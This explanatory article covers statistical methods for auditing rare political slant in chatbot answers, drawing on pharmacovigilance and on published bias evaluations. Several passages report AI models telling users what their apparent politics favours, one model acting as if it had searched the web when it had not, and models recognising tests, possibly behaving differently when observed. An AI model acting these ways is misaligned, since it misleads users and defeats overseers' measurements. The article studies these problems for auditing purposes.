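# Detecting rare and subtle ideological slant in AI model outputs

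## What a rare ideological nudge is, and why drug safety offers methods

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The text a person types is the prompt, and the reply is the output. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known product of this kind. People use such products to explain ballot measures, summarise court rulings and draft letters to officials, as well as for many tasks unrelated to politics.

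Slant is the tendency of an answer to favour one side of a political or ideological dispute, under a stated definition. A nudge is an instance of slant slight enough that a reader may not notice it, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers usually look for slant by asking a model a fixed list of political questions and scoring the replies. This works when slant is strong and frequent, but it works badly when slant appears in one answer out of ten thousand or is too small to see in any single answer. Drug regulators have long faced a similar difficulty with side effects that occur in very few patients, and have developed statistical methods for it. An auditor (anyone who tests a model by sampling and labelling its outputs) can use several of these methods.

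### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose an answer about rent control has reached the words "Most economists". The model might give "argue" a probability of 20%, "oppose" 5% and "ridicule" 0.01%. The unlikely word will occasionally be drawn, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, a single odd draw can change the direction of the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer hardly varies from one run to the next.

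A single answer can fail to reveal what a model does on other random draws. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The number of answers also affected how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of answers per request passed about 1,000, and to more of them after that. The experiment measured harm and not slant, but a single answer can miss any feature that depends on random draws.

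*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one randomly drawn output to that prompt shows a given behaviour. A single output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but the probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and for many prompts it is small but nonzero.

### Three kinds of nudge

The base rate of slant is the true share of outputs in a stated set of conversations that are slanted under a stated definition. If each conversation yields one answer, the expected base rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities:

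base rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where N is the number of conversations and each p is the probability of a slanted answer in one of them. Very different patterns can produce the same average, and an audit that suits one pattern may be useless for another.

Slant can be marked but appear in only a few outputs. Suppose users ask for a neutral summary of a ballot measure on rent control. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the model gives the arguments on both sides, and in the remaining case it leaves out every argument against the measure. The difference would be obvious to anyone who compared the two versions, but a user who gets the one-sided summary sees only that one. Here every p is about 0.0001, so the auditor can detect the slant only by collecting a great many answers, though it matters little which users' conversations they come from.

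Slant can also be conditional. A model might give almost everyone a balanced answer on the minimum wage, but drop the evidence in favour of an increase whenever the user mentions owning a restaurant. If such users account for one conversation in 10,000, the base rate is again 0.0001, but now p is close to 1 in those conversations and close to 0 in all the others. An auditor who asked the plain question 50,000 times could expect about five slanted answers if the slant were random, but none if it depended on the user mentioning a restaurant. Repeating the question more times would not help, because the auditor needs to vary the prompts in the right way, and that requires some idea of what might trigger the slant.

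There is evidence that real slant depends on conditions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the answers furthest. The user's apparent identity may matter too. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires. With the usual wording, all six scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, a 62-item quiz that places people on an ideological scale. The paper argues that such a score may reflect an interaction between the model and the kind of person who seems to be asking. If so, a score obtained with the usual wording may not hold for users who present themselves differently.

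An auditor can't detect a slight shift spread over many outputs by looking at individual answers. Suppose a model's answers on nuclear power used to give an average of 50% of their length to its benefits and the rest to its drawbacks, and that after an update the average share for benefits is 52%. Individual answers vary much more than that, say with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so an answer at 52% wouldn't look slanted. Many of the old answers were further from 50%. But the average of 1,000 answers varies by only about 0.3 points from one sample to the next (10 divided by the square root of 1,000), so a shift of two points would be clear. The auditor therefore has to score every answer on a scale and compare whole collections of answers, because counting the ones that look slanted would waste most of the information.

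### Rare slant at the scale of daily use

A rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds negligible, and for one user it nearly is: someone who reads ten answers a day would meet a slanted one about every three years. The total is another matter. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of the study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), *How People Use ChatGPT*. With one answer to each message,

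2,500,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 250,000 slanted answers a day,

or about 91 million a year, from one product. (The rate is not a far-fetched one: OpenAI puts the share of ChatGPT responses with any sign of political bias below 0.01%.)

The message count is probably out of date. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion for September 2026. If each user still sends as many messages, the daily total is now around 4.3 billion and the number of slanted answers around 430,000.

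Most of those messages have no political content, so the meaning of "1 in 10,000" depends heavily on which messages the rate covers. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. That figure is only a rough guide, because the collections are not a representative sample of users and it counts conversations rather than messages. If 3.9% of messages are political, a rate of 1 in 10,000 among political answers alone would mean a little under 10,000 slanted answers a day in the mid-2025 traffic. If the rate instead applies to all answers, and every slanted one is political, then about 1 in 390 political answers is slanted, which is no longer very rare. A base rate therefore means little until the auditor names the sampling frame, the set of conversations from which the audit draws its sample.

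Zu also found that people with political requests mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and much less often stated an opinion. Someone who wants a document explained has less reason to watch for slant than someone who wants to argue.

This arithmetic shows that a small rate alone cannot tell us whether slant matters, but it doesn't measure harm. If slanted answers leaned left half the time and right half the time, their effects on public opinion might roughly cancel, though each would still mislead the person who read it. A single lopsided paragraph may also change nobody's mind.

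### Errors, power and uncertainty

An audit draws conclusions about a large body of outputs from a much smaller sample, so it can be wrong by chance alone. A false positive is a finding of slant where none exists, and a false negative is a failure to find slant that exists. Either error can occur when the judge, the person or model that labels outputs as slanted or not, mislabels a single answer. Either can also occur in the audit's overall conclusion about a model or a topic, even if the judge labelled every answer correctly.

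An audit's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose slant appears at random in 1 answer out of 10,000 and an auditor reads 1,000 answers. The probability that all of them are free of slant is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. The audit therefore has less than a 10% chance of including even one slanted answer, so finding none is very weak evidence that the model is free of slant.

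The same calculation corrects a common mistake about rare events. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but in a footnote they equate this average with certainty of at least one on any given day. The probability is about 63%, because some days bring two or three and others bring none.

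A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. If an auditor finds 20 slanted answers among 200,000, the best estimate of the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5 in 10,000. The 95% means that if many auditors drew samples of this size and calculated intervals in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so the whole interval can be too high or too low if the judge uses a poor definition of slant or the sample comes from the wrong conversations.

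### What drug-safety surveillance does

Clinical trials done before a medicine goes on sale are large enough to show whether it works, but usually too small to show its rare harms. Onakpoya explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If the reaction affects 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size has only about a one in four chance of including a case. Yet if a million people later take the medicine, about 100 of them will have the reaction. Onakpoya adds that investigators do not always report the uncommon events they record. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines for harms after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance or post-marketing surveillance.

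Developers of language models are in much the same position. Jones and colleagues point out that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of prompts, while a model in public use handles billions of queries a day.

Drug safety monitoring relies largely on reports from doctors, patients and others who suspect that a drug caused a reaction. Regulators and companies collect these reports. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) uses almost 40 million of them from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. Patients who took a drug and felt fine do not appear in such a database, so analysts cannot divide the number of reactions by the number of patients. Instead, they check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. An excess is called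 a signal, which warrants investigation but does not establish a cause.

One of the cases that Fusaroli and colleagues work through shows the reason for that caution. VigiBase held 36 reports of growth retardation after polio vaccination, compared with the 11 expected from reports for other drugs. But polio vaccine recipients are mostly infants, and infants are also the people in whom doctors notice poor growth. When the researchers compared children aged between 28 days and two years only with others of that age, they found 34 reports against an expected 31, and the apparent effect disappeared.

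Auditors of language models have some advantages over those who monitor drug safety. They can draw their own sample, so they know how many answers they examined, including those without slant. They can also give the same model the same prompt a thousand times, whereas a doctor can't give a patient the same first dose twice. Auditors would be unwise to wait for users to complain, since a nudge is by definition something users may miss. Publicity also distorts complaints. Fusaroli and colleagues found 42 reports linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism in 1999, when 0.4 were expected, and attribute the surge to a fraudulent publication that has since been retracted. A widely shared screenshot of one bad answer could cause a similar surge in complaints about a chatbot. The auditors' great disadvantage is that people disagree about which answers are slanted, while doctors can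 usually agree on whether a patient had a stroke.

Four methods from drug safety and related statistics apply to rare slant. Using sample-size rules, an auditor can calculate how many outputs to examine for a good chance of seeing slant that occurs at a given rate, or how high the rate could still be after a search that found none. With disproportionality analysis, an auditor checks whether one group of outputs, such as those on one topic or from one model, has more flagged outputs than expected from a comparison group. This helps when the auditor does not know in advance where the slant lies.

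An auditor who tests 100 topics and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive on each can expect about five false positives from a model with no slant. False-discovery control sets a stricter threshold to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Drug-safety analysts do not always apply it. For example, the measure that Fusaroli and colleagues use pulls weak results towards zero, which reduces false positives without guaranteeing any particular rate of them.

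Repeated checks over time raise a similar problem. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Sequential testing sets thresholds that account for all the planned checks, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at the level chosen in advance. An auditor can then examine results as they arrive and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

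## Choosing the conversations to test and scoring slant in them

All of these methods start from answers that a judge has labelled or scored. The results apply only to the conversations that produced those answers, and only to slant as the judge defines it, so an auditor has to choose the conversations and the definition of slant before counting anything. The three main sources of conversations are test prompts written by auditors, real traffic, and simulated users, which are scripts that chat to the model for several turns before asking a political question.

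| Sampling frame | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written test prompts | How models, topics or wordings compare on the same questions | How often users receive slanted answers | Anyone who can query the model |
| Real traffic | The base rate in the traffic sampled | The effect of one user trait by itself, because users with different politics also ask different questions | Developers; outsiders have only public chat logs |
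| Simulated users | The effect of a trait that the auditor assigns at random | How many real users behave like the script | Anyone who can query the model and pay for long conversations |

### OpenAI's test prompts

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used both written prompts and real traffic. The written set has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The topics came from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes over issues such as parenting and gender roles. In the neutral prompt on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal version, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". In the charged conservative version, the user describes an invasion and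 asks why the military isn't making the border safer. Some prompts hardly look political, such as a question about whether young mothers are happy.

The judge was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the four models under test. It scored each answer on five axes:

- user invalidation, where the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- user escalation, where it repeats and amplifies the political stance in the prompt;
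- personal political expression, where the model presents a political opinion as its own;
- asymmetric coverage, where it emphasises one legitimate view and neglects others, although the user did not ask for one side only;
- political refusal, where it declines a political question without a valid reason.

The judge then combined these into a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 for its older models, o3 and GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even these scored above zero.

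Because every model gets the same prompts, such a test is good for comparing models, or for comparing charged and neutral wordings. It can't measure how often users encounter slant, because the average depends on the mix of prompts the auditor chose. Suppose a model slants 20% of its answers to charged prompts and 1% of its answers to all others. Two of OpenAI's five versions are charged, so on a test set with that mix, the model would slant 40% × 20% + 60% × 1% = 8.6% of its answers. If only 1% of real prompts were charged, the same model would slant about 1.2% of its answers to users. OpenAI says that its neutral and mildly slanted prompts resemble typical use.

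### What "under 0.01% of all responses" means

OpenAI also scored a sample of real ChatGPT traffic by the same method and estimated that under 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes, computer code and homework help. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries.

If every biased answer is political, the rate among political answers is

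rate among political answers = rate among all answers / political share of answers

OpenAI does not publish the share of its traffic that is political. If it were 1%, an overall bias rate of 0.01% would mean that 0.01% / 1% = 1% of political answers showed bias. OpenAI gives 0.01% as an upper limit, so on that assumption up to one political answer in 100 could be biased.

Public chat logs give some idea of the real share of political conversations, though it varies between them. Zu found political content in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, a collection from people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The share was 18.7% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users made public through share links. The ceiling would be about 1 in 330 political answers with the WildChat share and about 1 in 1,900 with the ShareChat share. Zu's definition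 of politics is broad and includes questions about benefits and official forms. Elections and voting make up only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16% of all its conversations. If all of the slant fell there, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean slant in about 6% of answers about elections.

OpenAI does not state how many responses it sampled, how many were political or how many the judge flagged, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval for the estimate. If the sample held 20,000 responses, for example, a true rate of 0.01% would still leave a 13.5% chance of finding no biased answers. The company also gives no error rate for the judge on real traffic, which matters because the judge flags so few answers. Nor does it give the score at which an answer counts as showing "signs" of bias, though the cut-off was presumably above zero, since even the reference answers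 did not reach zero. The evaluation also left out behaviour tied to web search, and OpenAI developed it on US English conversations before testing it elsewhere. The estimate is useful evidence that obvious slant is uncommon in ChatGPT's traffic as a whole, but readers can learn little from it about how common slant is when people ask about politics.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

OpenAI's judge compares each answer with an ideal of objectivity, while Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares two answers with each other. Each test consists of two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing sides. One prompt might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other might ask it to argue for the Republicans'. The set has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of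 evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers on three criteria. The main one was even-handedness, meaning that both requests receive similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two were whether the answers acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model can score well on even-handedness and still acknowledge opposing views in fewer than half of its answers, as Opus 4.1 (46%), Sonnet 4.5 (35%) and Grok 4 (34%) did. Llama 4 acknowledged them in 31%.

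Pairing opposing requests makes the auditor's job easier. The auditor only has to judge whether the essay for one side of gun control is as good as the essay for the other, without deciding what a perfectly neutral essay would look like. But the design can miss slant in answers to neutral questions. A request to summarize a ballot measure has no opposing version to pair it with, so the test would not detect a one-sided summary.

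The ranking of the six models should also be interpreted carefully. Anthropic ran its own models with its consumer app's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness. So GPT-5's fifth place does not contradict OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was its least biased model, which also came from comparing GPT-5 only with OpenAI's earlier models, by a different standard.

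The choice of judge made a modest difference overall, with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreeing about the even-handedness of 92% of pairs. They differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as slant depends on how slant is defined, so a judge needs a definition that covers such cases.

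Anthropic published the prompts and the judge's instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test or replace the judge. It also acknowledges that the test covers one answer to one short prompt, deals mainly with US politics, and gives every pair equal weight regardless of how much people care about the topic. A score of 95% therefore does not mean that 95% of Claude's political conversations are even-handed.

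### The lean depends on the questions

Researchers outside the companies have more often used political questionnaires. The same model can get different results depending on the questions and the rule for scoring the answers.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real Swiss referenda. He first gave 66 models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models tended to agree most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. Most of the eight models that answered often enough agreed most with centrist parties. Their agreement with the left-wing SP was 4 percentage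 points higher than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referenda. The sizes of these gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire has a four-point scale and a referendum has only two options, but this difference in format doesn't explain the reversal as easily.

The models' apparent move to the right when a decision is real may only reflect a habit of voting no. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was the progressive vote, and 94% of those where a yes was the conservative vote. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often, so under the scoring rule a model that votes no on nearly everything will appear to disagree with them.

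The opposite habit, agreeing with everything, can also distort a questionnaire. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel classified the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on 20. A respondent who mildly agreed with every statement would therefore score (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26 points to the right on a scale from −2 to 2, without holding any consistent view. The six models they tested still scored on the left, so the imbalance probably hides some of their lean on this test.

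The people researchers compare a model with also matter. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with US voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. On survey questions, every model fell on the Democrats' side of the scale. On Supreme Court cases, most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. But many of those cases were unanimous or nearly so, and unanimous cases can't show whether a model leans left or right.

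Auditors can reduce their influence on a test by not choosing its questions by hand. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses every motion that came to a vote within a set period in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, which yields thousands of items. These motions are a fair sample of what parliaments vote on, but users ask chatbots about other things and rarely ask them to vote.

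### How the asker's identity changes the answer

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and varied the person who seemed to be asking. They first gave six models 1,643 questionnaire items with no introduction. They then repeated 587 of them under six conditions, five of which began with a sentence about the asker. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

Their main measure used survey questions that the Pew Research Center had already put to Americans. For each question, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of items when the prompt gave no identity. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, to 14–43%, so all six models were closer to Republicans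 on most items. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the figure rose to 85–93%.

The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by distance from the parties' answers. Part of that difference must come from the starting point, because if a model already sides with Democrats on 75% of items, its agreement with them can rise by at most 25 points but fall by up to 75. The researchers report that the models furthest to the left at the start also moved furthest to the right, and take this as evidence that the models accommodate the asker. But this correlation is weak evidence of why the models moved, because if all six ended up in a similar place for any reason, those that started further left would have moved further.

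In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. When the asker stated no identity, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. The researchers accept that some of the shift may still come from models treating "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in character. Either way, a score from a prompt without an identity only shows an auditor how the model answers one kind of asker.

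But few users announce their party in the first sentence. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, built conversations in which a simulated user reveals a political outlook gradually. The user greets the model, explains why a topic is on their mind, and shares their opinion over several turns. The user then asks the test question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and presses twice for a direct answer. The experiment covered six models and five topics, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and identity, or 7,500 in total. Two models judged whether each answer took a position and, if it did, placed that position on a scale from 0 to 10.

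On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. Their average ranged from 8.4 (close to legal in all cases) for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 usually declined to take a position, but it took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users (48 of the 139 that the judges agreed on), compared with about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma, an open model from Google, never took a position.

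An average score would hide most of this. Timoneda points out that three different models could all average 5: one that refuses to answer anyone (if refusals count as 5), one that gives everyone the same balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. No user could detect the third model's slant from their own conversation, because it shows only when conversations with different users are compared. The auditor should therefore record refusals separately and report scores for each kind of user before averaging them.

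Because Timoneda assigned the identities at random, differences between the answers the simulated users received can be attributed to what the users said. The design does not measure how often these differences occur in practice, since nobody knows how many people discuss abortion with a chatbot for seven turns and then demand its opinion. It is also suited to large effects and would probably miss rare ones. If a model slanted 1 answer in 10,000 at random, the 150 answers in one combination would have only about a 1.5% chance of including a slanted one.

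### Who can sample real conversations

Only real traffic contains users, topics and phrasings in their actual proportions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that uses such traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and let a new model write the next reply. A judge then counts the undesirable replies. The researchers tracked problems such as sexual content and deception about tool use, but an auditor could score the same replies for slant.

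They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases and compared many of their forecasts with the rates they later measured in use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. For a rate near 1 in 10,000, an error of that size would matter more than the random sampling error in most large audits.

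Even a developer's traffic sample is incomplete. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' conversations, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. The sample therefore misses conversations in which someone uploads a party manifesto for a summary or uses a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

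Outside auditors generally can't get such data because the conversations are private. Public logs are the nearest substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of undesirable behaviour in those replies with the rates in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They were much worse for behaviour tied to long tasks with tools, which is rare in these mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024.

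This is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but political conversations are a small part of the collection. If 3.3% of 100,000 conversations are political, an auditor has about 3,300 of them. With one reply per conversation and a slant rate of 1 in 10,000 political answers, that sample would produce an average of 0.33 slanted answers, which is too few to reveal the slant. In the full collection, the roughly 3.2 million WildChat conversations that Zu analysed include about 105,000 political ones, which would produce about ten slanted answers at the same rate. Generating more replies to each conversation would help if the slant appeared at random, but less if it depended on what the user said.

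About a thousand real conversations can be enough to detect more common slant. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT chats and gave the users' questions to five newer models. A panel of three models labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral by majority vote. The panel labelled 12.8% of the original ChatGPT answers liberal and 6.5% conservative, compared with 29.6% liberal and 6.0% conservative for Mistral Large 3. Grok 4.1 Fast had 20.4% liberal and 13.4% conservative answers, a net lean of only 7 points, although it was neutral less often than any other model except Mistral Large 3. An audit that reported only the net lean would make Grok look nearly as balanced as the original ChatGPT. The judges often disagreed, so the percentages depend heavily on the choice of judges.

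Filtering for political conversations can also miss slant in answers to other questions. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers, which could include advice on where to live or which school to choose. To cover such answers, an auditor has to sample from all traffic, most of which will contain nothing of interest.

### Nudges whose trigger lies outside the frame

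Suppose a nudge appears only under some condition, such as a user who mentions owning a restaurant. Let q be the share of conversations in the sampling frame that meet the condition, and p the probability of a slanted answer when they do. If an auditor draws n conversations at random, the chance of finding at least one slanted answer is

1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ

As long as q and p are both above zero, the chance of finding the nudge approaches 1 as n grows, though it may take millions of conversations. But if no conversation in the frame meets the condition, q is zero and so is the chance of finding the nudge, however large n is. The auditor would find no slant, and with a larger sample the confidence interval would shrink towards zero. The result would then look more convincing, even though it would be correct only for conversations that never trigger the nudge.

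The experiments above suggest what can act as a trigger. One example is language. Barmettler found that Mistral voted yes on 17% of referenda in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, though, so the 82% figure is based on fewer than 30 answers. The amount of background can also matter. Gemini refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when it had only a short summary, but 13% when it had the full text.

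The length of the test conversations also matters. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude's replies stayed neutral through strongly conservative users' first three statements of their views, and leaned towards the users' side only after the fourth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could not have revealed this with any number of prompts, because Anthropic's ends after one reply and, by Timoneda's account, so does OpenAI's.

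The date of the conversations also matters. Zu found that political messages from US users became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. An audit of conversations from the previous spring is unlikely to detect slant that appears only in arguments about an election result.

An auditor can add plausible triggers to the test conversations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five identities, four languages, three conversation lengths and 100 topics make 6,000 combinations, and testing each with 50 conversations requires 300,000 conversations. Oversampling suspicious combinations saves effort, but only if the auditor has thought of the ones that trigger the slant.

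The auditor can at least calculate how much the missing conversations could change the result. Suppose the sampling frame covers 80% of a model's traffic, and the audit establishes that at most 0.01% of answers there are slanted. With no information about the other 20%, the auditor has to allow that every answer there could be slanted, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 100%, or just over 20%. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but ruling it out requires information about the missing conversations, because more data from the 80% cannot lower the second term.

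### When the model recognises the test

If a model answers more carefully when a prompt looks like an evaluation, an audit made of such prompts will measure more careful behaviour than users get.

Models can tell evaluations from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real traffic or an evaluation. It classified 98.9–100% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes two other ways a model may recognise a test. The model may remember a well-known test from its training data, or work out from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. Political questionnaires offer all of these clues. When Törnberg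 and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's answers. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. But the same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when they state in their reasoning that they are being tested. Other work it cites treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities.

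The evidence is thinner for political slant. Introducing the asker as an AI audit researcher changed Törnberg and Schimmel's results by no more than five percentage points for any model. That could mean recognizing a test doesn't matter, or that the models had already assumed a researcher was asking. The experimenters also introduced the asker as a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American", and the answers moved far less than when the asker was a conservative Republican. But in two of those three introductions the asker said they were answering a survey, so these conditions don't show how the models would respond to a question that looked like everyday use.

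If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this could bias the audit in either direction. A model trained to be even-handed might answer more carefully when it detects a test, so the audit would underestimate slant. A model that tends to please the asker might lean further left in the audit than it does with most users if it infers that the asker is a left-leaning academic.

An auditor who finds no remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning can't conclude that the model didn't recognize the test. In the ordinary capability tests that Williams and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning, yet it identified nearly all of the tests as evaluations when asked. A model's internal activity may also contain signs of recognition that never appear in its text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a linear probe,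 a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal numbers, and in all six the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

A better precaution is to use prompts that the model is less likely to recognise as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as evaluations, almost the same rate as for untouched traffic. Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, although a public collection that becomes a standard test may eventually enter the training data and become recognisable.

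## How many outputs an audit needs

Once an auditor has chosen the conversations and defined slant, the number of outputs limits how rare a slant the audit can find. Measuring how common slanted answers are can take about thirty times as many outputs as finding a single one. The simplest calculations assume that the auditor draws every output independently from the sampling frame and has a perfect judge, which flags every slanted answer and no others. A real judge's errors usually raise the number of outputs needed, and can raise it enormously when slanted answers are rare.

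### What a sample without slant rules out

Let p be the base rate of slant and n the number of outputs. Each output has a probability of 1 − p of being free of slant, so the probability that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

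(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves this by taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), or about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an audit finds no slanted outputs in a sample of n, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on that side, and its upper end is about 3.7/n.

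An auditor who finds no slant in 500 outputs can rule out only rates above about 0.6% (3/500). OpenAI's written test set is about this size, and 0.6% is 60 times the 0.01% that the company gives as the upper limit for slant in real traffic.

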